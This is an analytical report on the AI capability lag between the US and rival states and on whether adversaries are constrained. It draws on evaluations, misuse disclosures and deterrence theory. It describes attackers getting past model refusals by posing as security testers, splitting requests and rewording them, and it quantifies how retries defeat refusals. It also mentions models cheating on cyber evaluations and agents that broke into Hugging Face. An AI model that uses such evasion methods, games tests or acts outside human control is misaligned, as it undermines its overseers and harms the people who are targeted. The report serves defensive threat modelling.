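Chips matter much more for an operation that needs a huge number of agents, such as a mass search for scientific breakthroughs. With a sixteenth of America's usable computing power, China could run 6,250 agents for every 100,000 American ones, if both countries gave the same share to agents and each agent needed the same amount. The two countries could then differ greatly in what they can do, even if China's AI were only slightly behind in quality.

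Efficient models reduce that difference. AISI estimated that a full run of DeepSeek V4 cost $1.19 at the developer's advertised prices, compared with $85 for Claude Opus 4.6. But DeepSeek V4 was much less capable in the simulated networks, and because of a price war in China, companies may be charging less than their models cost to run. Chip shortages may also delay new models. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Z.ai delayed its planned releases because it had lost access to advanced chips.

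### What officials say

These measurements support Representative Garbarino's claim in June that China was "months, if not now weeks" from matching American models only as far as "months", since no independent test puts the general lag at weeks. Developers' own comparisons come closest, at about two months for DeepSeek V4 and less for GLM-5.2's coding. Also in June, Andrew Strait of AISI said open models might be only five to seven months behind (Figueiredo, 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*). Garbarino may have seen secret evidence of a theft or an unreleased model, which public tests would miss.

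The Five Eyes agencies' warning that the timeline "is not years, it is months" fits the measurements better. Claims of a longer lag need checking too. Tom's Hardware reported in November that limits on renting chips and tougher defences against distillation could widen the gap to nine months, but it did not say who made the estimate. Both causes are plausible, but the rental rule was only days old, so it could hardly have affected any model already on sale.

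### A defensible range for each actor

For cyber operations, the independent evidence supports a lag of four to eight months for an actor that runs the best open-weight model. The low end comes from AISI's narrow tasks and the high end from CAISI's general score for DeepSeek V4. The ranges below measure the lag from the public release of an American model. The low end for China is three months, a judgement that allows for models its services may use before their release.

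| Actor | Lag with a model it runs itself | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Major rival state (China) | 3 to 8 months | Moderate for the models, low for what its services have installed |
| Smaller hostile state | 4 to 8 months, plus time to find chips and install the model | Moderate for the model, low for the delay |
| Criminal group | 4 to 8 months on rented machines | Moderate |
| Lone attacker | 4 to 8 months on rented machines, up to a year on a home computer | Low |

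The figure for home computers comes from Epoch AI, which found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the frontier within a year or less. None of the four actors lags behind public models while it has a working account on the best American service. Planners should therefore treat hosted access as a separate case rather than average it into the range.

None of these ranges should be used for biological or conventional weapons. On FrontierScience, a set of difficult science problems, DeepSeek V4 scored 74% in CAISI's spring evaluation, compared with 72% for Claude Opus 4.6, a model about two months older. The lag in written scientific knowledge may therefore be shorter than the lag in hacking. But exam scores are a poor guide to whether a model could help someone make a pathogen or a missile, and no one has publicly measured the lag for either.

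## Whether adversaries are really unconstrained

An adversary with a strong model may still be unable or unwilling to use it freely. The model's developer can ban the adversary or refuse its requests, the adversary's leaders may distrust the model, and its enemies may retaliate. Most public evidence on how far these constraints limit real adversaries comes from one company, Anthropic, and much of it concerns China.

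### An espionage campaign run largely by an agent

Anthropic's coding agent did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work in a September 2025 espionage campaign that the company attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls the campaign GTG-1002 and lists large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies among its roughly 30 targets.

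People still made the main decisions but spent little time on them. In one example, the agent worked for one to four hours to find a weakness and prepare an attack, and an operator then took two to ten minutes to review and approve the result. At ten minutes for each four-hour task, one operator could in principle supervise 24 tasks at once.

That was impossible in practice because the operators had to check the agent's output for false claims, such as passwords that did not work. If checking took another 50 minutes per task, the same operator could supervise only four. If the few successful intrusions numbered five, the campaign succeeded against about one target in six. Better models will probably make fewer such errors, so a planner should not count on this constraint lasting.

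The operators also had to deceive the model by claiming to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences. The campaign went on long enough to be detected, and Anthropic banned their accounts. GTG-1002 was therefore partly constrained by the model's refusals and its supplier's monitoring, although nothing suggests that anyone in China tried to stop it.

### Five state-linked cases from 2026

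Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Many of these operations, including the five below, have links to states.

| Who, in Anthropic's assessment | Aim | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese defence researcher linked to the military's Academy of Military Sciences | Software to plan the jamming of radars and the suppression of air defences | About 16 modules, with a default scenario of 12 targets in Taiwan |
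| An actor linked to Iran | Targeting recommendations against US naval forces | Handbooks for tracking ships and a list of US personnel, all from public sources |
| A Russian speaker whose methods and targets fit state espionage | Intelligence on Ukraine, European governments and drone makers | More than 20 organisations targeted, and mail stolen from at least eight |
| Local police and state security bodies in China | Monitoring of dissidents at home and abroad | Daily reports to superiors, and ten private citizens named for "control" |
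| A consultant working with Mali's intelligence service | Interception on all three national mobile networks | A system covering about 25 million SIM cards, now in use |

These users appear to face few legal or political checks at home. Malian law requires a court order to disclose certain surveillance records, but the consultant designed the system to get round it. Anyone in the intelligence service can ask for a file on a telephone number without showing a warrant. In China the users were the authorities themselves, and "control" could mean coercive questioning or close monitoring of a person's movements. A separate Chinese office that gathers intelligence on religious groups now produces thousands of investigations a month by itself, where it once needed many teams of analysts.

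Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* reports that, according to Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, AI is making state surveillance cheaper without fundamentally changing whom governments watch. Cheaper surveillance matters more to the people being watched than to a foreign defence ministry. The Taiwan software is more directly relevant to military planning because it ranked an opponent's radars, missile sites and command posts by value and vulnerability, and modelled American-made Patriot and THAAD air defences. But armed forces plan for many wars they never fight, so the software is better evidence of what the Chinese military wants to be able to do than of a decision to attack.

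All five operations used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. Anthropic found no misuse of its stronger Fable and Mythos models except in one case of distillation. These cases alone don't show whether the safeguards on the stronger models worked or the weaker models were good enough for these jobs.

Anthropic sees only what happens on its own platform, and it made the attributions itself. It also chose its most notable cases rather than typical ones. Its confidence varies, and in another operation, against Uyghurs in Syria, it had only low confidence that the user was a contractor rather than Chinese state security itself. The Russian case has some outside support, since Microsoft described the same method of theft in July 2026.

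The limited view also biases the evidence, because Anthropic's records cover only people who chose a service that can refuse requests and close accounts. A state that runs its own model for the same purpose doesn't appear in them. The researcher behind the Taiwan software used Anthropic's service but had also connected the software to a second model on an internal network.

### How well refusals and bans work

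Claude's refusals slowed these users but rarely stopped them. Claude refused nine of ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian malware developer, but was less consistent when the developer split the work into smaller, harmless-looking tasks. It also refused to write a report on suppressing unrest for a user linked to a Chinese police academy, but provided the names of the ten citizens after the user reworded the request.

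Repeating a request improves an attacker's chance of getting an answer. If a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and each attempt is independent, someone who rewords a request ten times has about a 65% chance of getting at least one answer. Each attempt also gives the developer another chance to notice the misuse, but a state can tolerate losing accounts. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the operator of a platform that gave virologists access to its models in countries where Anthropic does not offer them. Some of the virologists used the models for work connected with a military institute. The operator was back within days, and later versions of the platform used more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse.

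Safeguards had a clearer effect in another biological case. A researcher outside the United States spent weeks planning work on bird flu viruses adapted to mammals, but Anthropic's filters blocked the riskiest requests on all but its weakest models. The company judged the uplift to be limited and mostly clerical, and it does not claim that the researcher meant harm. Restricting the strongest models can therefore reduce how much help someone gets, even if it doesn't keep them off the service.

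Attackers can also stop using Anthropic's models. Klein told Axios that some had moved to open-source models once Anthropic's enforcement became too much trouble, and Mali's system runs on local models that Anthropic cannot switch off. Refusals delay and inconvenience an intelligence service with technical staff, but restraints within the state are more important.

### Restraints inside China

The Communist Party controls what Chinese chatbots tell the public. Since August 2023, providers that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to uphold "core socialist values". The rules exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public, so they place few limits on a military laboratory. Party control of output can also make a model more useful to the state. One Chinese contractor had Claude write "Taiwan authorities" instead of "Taiwan government"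 and put scare quotes around "human rights violations", then used the results in briefings for officials.

Party control of the armed forces is a more plausible restraint. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) serves the party, and political officers share authority with its commanders. Leaders who insist on that arrangement have reason not to hand decisions to a machine whose reasoning they cannot inspect, though those who distrust their generals might prefer a machine that follows orders from the centre. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI" is the Trump administration's abbreviation for superintelligence), says the PLA has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. That aim gives the PLA a reason to delegate decisions to AI.

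Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) and found Chinese defence experts worried about poor data, vulnerable networks and whether they could trust AI systems in war. American officers have similar worries, so this restrains both sides and gives neither an obvious advantage. The restraint may also weaken in wartime, when it is most needed. Liao warns that, without clear limits on what to delegate, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

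Chinese officials also have a security reason for caution. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as their own, according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*. One user, who was probably affiliated with the PLA, unknowingly exposed surveillance footage of a tracked person to an American company this way. A security service can avoid this risk by running models on its own machines, but it needs chips to do so.

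China is still short of chips. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said on 20 November 2026 that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips and was "probably many years behind" in building its own (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He was defending his government's export policy, and the low orders are partly due to Beijing's advice to its companies. The shortage limits how many agents China can run, but not what Chinese officials allow each agent to do.

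Beijing may also start to restrict its best models. A column in Business Standard, written after Washington's June order against Anthropic, cites reports that China's commerce ministry had discussed limits on top models with major technology companies, possibly including export bans. Legal scholars had earlier discussed a law that could limit frontier systems to domestic release or bar their public release altogether. The columnist thinks the change may reflect real security concerns, since cheap models have been a way for China to extend its economic power.

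Such limits would restrain others more than the Chinese state. Criminals and smaller hostile states would no longer get new Chinese open-weight models, though they could keep the old ones, while Chinese intelligence services would presumably still have access to new models. Foreign evaluators would also lose access, and with it their best way of measuring how far behind China is.

None of this is strong evidence that Beijing holds back. In espionage and domestic surveillance, the documented cases suggest that the Chinese state uses whatever it can get. In combat, where an error could destroy Chinese forces or start an unwanted war, its leaders have better reasons for caution, but outsiders have little evidence of what they would do.

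### Restraint by threat of sabotage

Other governments might be able to create restraint where none exists. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then still at Scale AI, described a form of deterrence they call "mutual assured AI malfunction". It works like this:

1. A state begins a project that could produce AI powerful enough to dominate its rivals.
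2. The rivals detect the project through spies, satellites or cyber operations.
3. They threaten to disable it, starting with covert interference in training and going as far as missile strikes on data centres.
4. The state expects to lose the project if it continues, so it holds back or accepts limits that the others can verify.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the major powers are already close to this position, because data centres are large and vulnerable. To make it more stable, they recommend, among other things, that governments agree in advance how a confrontation would escalate and that companies build data centres far from cities. The approach is appealing because it doesn't depend on the adversary's goodwill. It would also apply to the United States, probably first, because American developers are ahead.

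Critics, including analysts at RAND, doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter states the way the threat of nuclear retaliation does. A nuclear attack is easy to recognise, but no visible event marks the moment when a training run becomes a bid for dominance. The threatened harm is also smaller and less certain, since a developer that keeps copies of its weights at several sites might lose only weeks of work. A state that expects sabotage also has reasons to hide its projects, bury its data centres or strike first.

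Generous and colleagues worry about the same kind of attack. They think a lead of several months in AI could tempt a rival to strike data centres, and they don't know how the victim would respond, or whether AI companies and scientists would be lawful targets in a war. They want states to agree on norms for attacks on AI infrastructure. A norm that ruled out such attacks would remove the threat that deterrence by sabotage depends on, so governments would have to choose between the norm and the deterrent, or agree on which attacks remained acceptable.

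Even if the threat of sabotage worked, it would not stop most of what adversaries have been seen to do. The Iranian handbooks, the Russian espionage and the Malian surveillance system all relied on existing models, and no government would bomb a data centre over any of them.

### How deterrence could fail

Deterrence of ordinary attacks depends on punishment. An attacker is deterred if

*p* × *C* > *G*,

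where *p* is the chance that the victim identifies and punishes the attacker, *C* is the cost of the punishment and *G* is what the attacker hopes to gain. Suppose the gain is worth 10 and the punishment would cost 50. With an 80% chance of punishment the expected cost is 40, and the attack is a bad idea. If the chance falls to 10%, the expected cost is 5 and the attack is worth making.

Generous and colleagues describe four ways in which AI could upset this calculation:

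- *A breakthrough stops the victim from responding.* The cost of punishment then falls towards zero. Because existing weapons take so long to change, Generous and colleagues suggest preparing a wide variety of means of attack, including some that the United States developed but never deployed, so that no single discovery defeats them all. They admit that this could start an arms race.
- *The victim cannot tell who attacked.* Satellites detect missile launches, and laboratories can trace nuclear material, but a germ that takes weeks to cause symptoms leaves a much weaker trail. AI could also produce disinformation to blame someone else.
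- *A crisis escalates too quickly.* AI-assisted harassment below the level of war could turn a small dispute into a large conflict without the usual intermediate steps. Leaders might also go to war more readily if machines did most of the fighting.
- *The attacker is an AI system outside human control.* Such a system might not care about punishment at all. Generous and colleagues want teams and resources ready for this case, and an isolated machine on which to study it.

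There is already evidence that attacks are becoming harder to attribute. Investigators used to treat sophisticated methods as a sign that a state was responsible, but Anthropic says this is no longer reliable because individuals can now run campaigns that needed skilled teams a year earlier. Hosted models partly make up for this because requests pass through the provider's systems, which allowed Anthropic to connect the Iranian and Chinese operations to particular users. An attacker that runs an open-weight model on its own machines leaves no such records with a foreign company, so the spread of these models weakens deterrence as well as safeguards.

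The escalation problem is harder to judge from experience, since no two countries with frontier AI have fought a war. It is also the problem on which an adversary's interests are closest to America's, because neither side gains from a war that neither intended. Talks between the United States and China have concentrated on it.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026, shortly before Xi Jinping visited Washington. At the summit, the two governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The governments also planned a channel for warning each other about dangerous AI incidents.

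Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks one likely reason to use the channel would be an autonomous agent breaking into computers in either country, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. Before the channel could work, both governments would have to make their companies report such incidents, then agree on which ones were serious enough to pass on. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

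A warning could prevent a government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but only if it came more quickly than OpenAI discovered its own agents' part in the Hugging Face attack. The channel would do little about deliberate attacks, and a state that had ordered one could use the channel to claim falsely that an agent had got out of control.

Bessent described wider aims in a speech in November. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), an article by the Russian state outlet Sputnik that quoted him at length. Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This appears to go further than the November 2024 agreement between Xi and President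 Biden that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The Shenzhen understanding is a weak restraint. VOA did not find it in any written statement issued after the talks. The Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), reports Xi as saying that AI must always remain under human control, which is broader and commits him to less. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and that they still have to decide what counts as a major operation and how much human participation is enough.

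The last of those questions matters most. A person approved each important step of the GTG-1002 campaign, sometimes after two minutes' review. If a commander gave an air strike the same attention, he would satisfy a rule that a human must be "involved" while leaving most of the judgement to the machine. An outside observer could not distinguish this from careful human judgement. A useful agreement would list specific decisions, such as the release of a nuclear weapon or the first strike on another country's territory, and specify what the person making them must know. Liao similarly points to the lack of concrete scenarios in which AI errors could start or prolong a war.

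The two governments also disagree about rules in general. In October China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, called for the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua, *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance*, 2026). Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" at the regional summit in Shenzhen. Either position could be self-serving, since China has more to gain from rules that bind the leading country. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks current relations may not allow much more than the limited results of the September summit.

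The talks still deserve a small place in a threat model because they make an accidental war somewhat less likely if the two sides use the channel. But they give no reason to assume that China will refrain from espionage, sabotage or using AI to choose targets. Russia, Iran and North Korea have made no comparable commitment to the United States.

### Criminals and lone attackers

Individuals and criminal groups are free of most of the restraints that apply to states. They have no party leadership to satisfy, no military chain of command and no data centre for a rival to threaten. CyberScoop describes several cases from the September report. A lone activist used stolen credentials for AI services to attack European political parties. Two Chinese undergraduates ran a system that flagged more than a dozen possible unknown software flaws in a month. Criminals affiliated with the ShinyHunters group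 took access tokens for more than 40 corporate customers in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

Some adversaries are also willing to remove people from lethal decisions. In 2026 a small team in Russia used Claude to develop software for a swarm of attack drones that could select targets, including people, and detonate without human approval. The team claimed to have state funding, but Anthropic could not confirm this and judged that they were freelancers. An agreement between presidents would not constrain such a team unless its government enforced the agreement.

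The same calculation of punishment and gain applies to criminals, but *p* is now the chance of arrest. It is high for a careless thief in a country with competent police, and close to zero for one whose government tolerates attacks on foreigners. States can raise *p* by prosecuting or extraditing their own criminals, and a treaty could require them to. The United States could use such a treaty to press Russia or China over criminals they shelter, but it would not help against an attacker whom nobody can identify.

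Practical limits constrain these groups more than they constrain states. In northern Yemen, a group of engineers used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, including one with an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometres. They test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic found no evidence that they had fielded a working weapon. A model can correct software overnight, but the engineers still had to build and fire another rocket.

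Computer crime has no such bottleneck, and Generous and colleagues admit they have found no satisfactory response to small groups with powerful tools. They consider civil defence, stronger safeguards and tougher action against proliferation. But governments dislike paying for protection against threats that may never appear, safeguards are easy to get round, and no country controls what others release. A criminal with an open-weight model is therefore closer than China to the unconstrained adversary of the worst-case assumption, but usually has a weaker model, less money and fewer people.

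## How much the newest model changes outcomes

A weaker model handicaps an attacker only if a better one would have changed the attack's result. Analysts can seldom tell this from real intrusions, because the targets and the attackers' skills vary. Tests that give several models the same task are a better guide, although their targets are easier than most real ones.

### Two months' difference on a simulated network

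The clearest comparison comes from "The Last Ones", the 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Mythos Preview, which followed two months later, averaged 22 and finished the whole attack in three of ten attempts. No model had finished it before, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

Anthropic then gave the institute a later version of Mythos Preview, which finished in six of ten attempts (AISI, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*). It also completed a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts. The first version had never completed Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the ordinary IT systems around the industrial ones.

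Ten attempts are too few to measure the gain exactly. Two equally good models that each succeeded 45% of the time would still differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of such comparisons. The Cooling Tower result and the security firm Irregular's separate test of complete attacks make luck a less likely explanation. In Irregular's test, Claude Opus 4.8 finished 16.6% of runs, Mythos Preview 29.2% and Mythos 5 36.7%, according to figures collected in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

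OpenAI released GPT-5.5 later in April, and it finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that the two models had reached a similar level, and that AISI sees such skills as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. If that is right, any developer that builds a model better at programming will probably also make it better at hacking. But GPT-5.5 had matched only the first version of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI estimates that the later version, which Project Glasswing's partners received, was about seven months ahead of the previous trend in cyber skill, compared with about three months for GPT-5.5. The uncertainty is large, at 3 to 13 months for Mythos Preview and 1 to 5 for GPT-5.5.

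All these runs began inside an undefended network, so AISI concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access to them. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, which is another reason to treat the scores as approximate.

### Why a small gain per step matters

If an attack has *n* independent steps and the model gets one try at each, with probability *p* of success, the whole attack succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. For 32 steps, that is about 19% when *p* = 0.95 and about 72% when *p* = 0.99, so an improvement of four percentage points per step almost quadruples the chance of finishing. In an attack with only three steps, the same improvement raises the chance from 86% to 97%, which few attackers would notice. This effect of the number of steps may explain why open-weight models trail further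 behind on simulated networks than on narrow tasks.

Neither assumption is quite true. If a model lacks a skill that one step requires, it will fail at that step every time, so the steps are not independent. There is some sign of this in the test results. If all 32 steps were equally hard, an average of 16 would imply that Opus 4.6 had about a 95% chance of completing each one and should have finished about two attempts in ten, but it finished none. That could be bad luck, or a few steps could be much harder than the rest. AISI found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

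Attackers can also try again, and this changes the result more.

| Illustrative attack | Chance of finishing at 95% per step | Chance of finishing at 99% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 3 steps, one try each | 86% | 97% |
| 32 steps, one try each | 19% | 72% |
| 32 steps, one retry allowed at each | 92% | 99.7% |
| 32 steps, unlimited retries, but each failure has a 50% chance of ending the operation | 44% | 85% |

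An attacker who can repeat a failed step once without anyone noticing gains little from the better model, because retrying achieves much the same result. But if defenders notice half of the failures and end the intrusion when they do, the better model regains much of its advantage because it makes fewer mistakes for them to notice. Good monitoring therefore reduces the chances of success with either model, but more so with the older one. The test results cannot confirm this because AISI was still planning networks with active defenders when it published the results.

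An older model cannot always match a newer one by using more tokens. AISI limited each run to 100 million tokens and found that recent models gained more from extra tokens than older ones did. Even a well-funded attacker therefore has reason to want the newest model, at least for long operations.

### Senator Warner's statement

Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 11 June 2026 that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours rather than weeks. He named General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and US Cyber Command, as his source. Taken literally, the remark would mean that one new model had made some of the world's best-protected networks indefensible.

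The best source on what happened is the Associated Press article *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems*. An anonymous official told the AP that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested highly secure government systems together as part of Project Glasswing. Mythos identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but the official cautioned that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic both declined to comment. The article therefore supports the claim that Mythos found some flaws quickly, but not that it broke into almost everything.

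Warner's remark spread widely through an article in *The Economist*, and social media users then turned it into a report that an outsider had breached the NSA. Shashank Joshi, who wrote the article, said it would be a mistake to read the quotation literally. He thought the result must have depended on other tools and "very particular conditions", and regretted not adding caveats, according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*. Warner had also been arguing for mandatory tests of new models before release, and a frightening example makes that argument more persuasive.

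More than 100 security experts and executives called the Mythos models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks", Associated Press reported. They wrote this in a letter asking the government to lift its June restrictions on Anthropic's models, so they had a reason to play down the dangers. But many of them said they regularly used other models, including open-source ones, for the same kind of work.

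Measuring whether a few months' lead mattered would require running an older model, or a skilled human team, on the same systems for the same number of hours. No such comparison is public. If Opus 4.6 would have found most of the same flaws, the Mythos test mainly showed how many weaknesses the government had left in its own systems. It is also unclear what access Mythos started with. A foreign attacker would first have to get onto networks that governments normally keep separate from the internet.

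The NSA's internal classified network was disrupted for several days in November, but this does not necessarily confirm Warner's claim. Matishak (2026), citing a source, reports in *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* that the cause was maintenance related to PHP, a programming language whose flaws became public in October. It was not known whether a person or an AI system had found the vulnerability that led to the maintenance.

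### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

Part of the disagreement about Mythos comes from treating finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits as one skill. A vulnerability is a weakness, such as code that lets an outsider write past the end of a block of memory, and an exploit is an input that uses the weakness to take control of the machine. An attacker needs both skills, but Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview improved on earlier models far more clearly at developing exploits than at finding vulnerabilities.

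The estimate that the newest model is seven months ahead of the trend comes from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploit development. Anthropic's own analysis supports it. Earlier models could rarely get a vulnerable program to run code of their choosing, whereas Mythos Preview often could. The best open-weight model never did so in the July test on browser engines. In exploit development, a few months of progress can determine whether a model produces a working attack.

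The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. At 21 organisations with access to Mythos Preview, the number of serious vulnerabilities on public record was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the project, and an older model might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in it and reported four others that were not real. curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than earlier tools.

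In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort tested small, much cheaper models on flaws that Anthropic had used to advertise Mythos Preview. He gave them only the relevant pieces of code. All eight models, including one that costs 11 cents per million tokens, found a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. Results varied on a subtler, 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. One model worked out the whole problem, while another assessed the code as robust.

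Fort founded AISLE, which sells a competing system for finding vulnerabilities. His conclusion that the system around a model matters more than the model is also an argument for his product, and he makes that argument openly in a later post, *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*. Anthropic has the opposite interest. Fort's results are useful because he published the prompts and answers, so others could check them.

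One reader found that a small model still reported a vulnerability after the FreeBSD code had been repaired. Fort repeated the test with six models, three times each. The models found the original flaw every time, but in 12 of the 18 runs they also reported a flaw in the repaired version. Only one model was right about both versions in every run. If a program has 10,000 functions and five are flawed, a model that finds all five but wrongly flags 10% of the others gives its reviewers about 1,000 false alarms.

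The small models also had help from Fort, who showed them the right function and told them which value came from the network and so might be under an attacker's control. The essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* objects that, with such hints, the models did not have to find the flaw themselves, as Mythos had. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes a second replication, in which the firm Vidoc Security used GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 with an open coding agent. Both models were on general sale before Mythos Preview appeared.

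Exploiting the FreeBSD flaw was harder than recognising it. Mythos Preview's attack needed more than 1,000 bytes of instructions, but the flaw had room for only about 304, so the model split the attack across 15 requests. When Fort described the size limit to the smaller models, none proposed that solution. Several suggested other ways round the limit, but he had not tested them, so it is unclear whether they would work.

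An attacker with an old model can easily get a long list of suspected flaws, but may need a human expert to identify the real ones or exploit them. The newest model saves expert time for a well-staffed intelligence service, while it can give a group without experts a skill it lacks.

### What attackers do with ordinary models

Most recorded attackers have not needed help from the newest model. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, before it gave any outside partner Mythos Preview. They matched each user's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. About 67% had used Claude to develop malware, but only 6.5% had used it for lateral movement, or spreading from one computer to others inside a network.

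Guru and colleagues gave each user a risk score based on the threat the user appeared to pose, the model's contribution, and the actual or possible harm. The share who scored medium or higher rose from 33% in the first six months of the year to 56% in the second, and more of them asked for help with work inside a network they had already entered. Anthropic's models improved a good deal over that period, which may explain part of the rise. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may also explain some of it.

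Technical skill was a poor guide to risk. Its correlation with the rest of the score was 0.28, so it accounted for only about 8% of the variation. The score measures how worrying a case is, not whether the attack succeeded, so this result does not show that skill no longer matters in an attack. The sample also excludes people whom Anthropic did not catch or whose activity it could not describe in detail, and skilled attackers may be more likely to be among them.

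GTG-1002, the Chinese espionage group from September 2025, received the highest possible score. It used 30 techniques, which is more than the median of 16 but no more than some low-risk users tried. It differed in the software its operators had built around Claude, which connected Anthropic's coding agent to open-source hacking tools so that the agent could carry out one stage of an attack after another. Building this software took engineering skill that a newer model would not have supplied automatically, though newer models are better at writing such software.

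Later operations fit the same pattern, including the state-linked ones that relied on Anthropic's weaker models. A better model might have helped GTG-1002 break into more of its targets, but it would have made little difference at a water utility that still used the default password.

These cases show which models were good enough, but not what attackers would have done with a better one. Few had the chance to try, because Anthropic restricted Mythos and added safeguards to Fable. If an attacker gave up on hacking a browser and stole a password instead, the record includes only the password theft.

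### Biology

In biology, a person has to carry out most of what a model suggests. The one randomised trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory work had 153 participants and used models from mid-2025. Its main measure was whether participants completed a whole sequence of laboratory tasks, and it found no significant benefit from AI. 5.2% of participants with access to AI succeeded, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

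Those percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76, so the trial could have detected only a very large effect. Even if AI had doubled the success rate, with ten people finishing instead of five, the difference would not have been statistically significant. The result is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not let most novices complete the work, but weak evidence that they gave no help.

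Better advice improves only some steps of a laboratory procedure. Suppose a novice succeeds 90% of the time at each of five steps that depend on knowledge, and 60% of the time at each of five that depend on manual skill. The novice would complete the whole procedure about 4.6% of the time (0.9⁵ × 0.6⁵). Advice that eliminated every knowledge error would raise that only to about 7.8%. Enough practice to bring the manual steps up to 90% would instead raise it to about 35%.

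The trial compared people with and without AI, so it can't show how much difference a lead of a few months in models makes. Models have also improved greatly since mid-2025, and no comparable trial with 2026 models has appeared. A newer model might be better at working out why an experiment failed, which would help with manual steps too. Novices also don't represent every adversary. A state programme already has trained staff and equipment, and it might gain more from a model that proposes new designs than from one that explains a procedure. Until someone tests these possibilities, planners should not treat the 2025 result as reassurance about current models.

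### When a few months decide the outcome

The newest model matters most where older ones fail even after repeated attempts. The best-documented example is writing exploits for browsers and other well-maintained software. Long operations on closely watched networks are probably another, although that conclusion depends more on the chain calculation than on tests. In both cases, a group without its own experts would gain the most, if it could get the model.

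Attackers need only persistence to exploit weak passwords and exposed equipment. The success of a large campaign depends heavily on whether they can build a reliable system around the model they have. Searching neglected code for flaws requires money for computing and people who can recognise false alarms. Making a pathogen or a missile requires materials, equipment and practice, and the public evidence does not yet show how much a newer model could reduce the practice needed.

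Timing also affects how much a lead matters. If an adversary's models reach today's level in four to eight months, it can usually wait for them, and it loses the chance to exploit a flaw only if the defender fixes it first. A state preparing for a war that may be years away can accept that delay, as Volt Typhoon's patience suggests. The lead matters much more in a crisis that begins before the adversary catches up, because the adversary then has to rely on the models, exploits and access it already has.

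## Building the threat model, with a worked example

A few months' lead in AI decides some attacks and makes little difference to others, so a planner has to work through one target and one adversary at a time. Take an invented company that runs the electricity grid of a country of 30 million people. Its government worries about a rival state with its own AI developers, such as China. The operator can build a threat model in nine steps:

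1. List the assets and the harm that would follow from losing them.
2. Place each possible attacker in a tier, according to what it can put into an operation.
3. Choose the route by which each attacker gets a model.
4. Estimate what that model can do, using tests with safeguards off, and adjust for the lag.
5. Remove political restraints on its use, but keep the physical ones.
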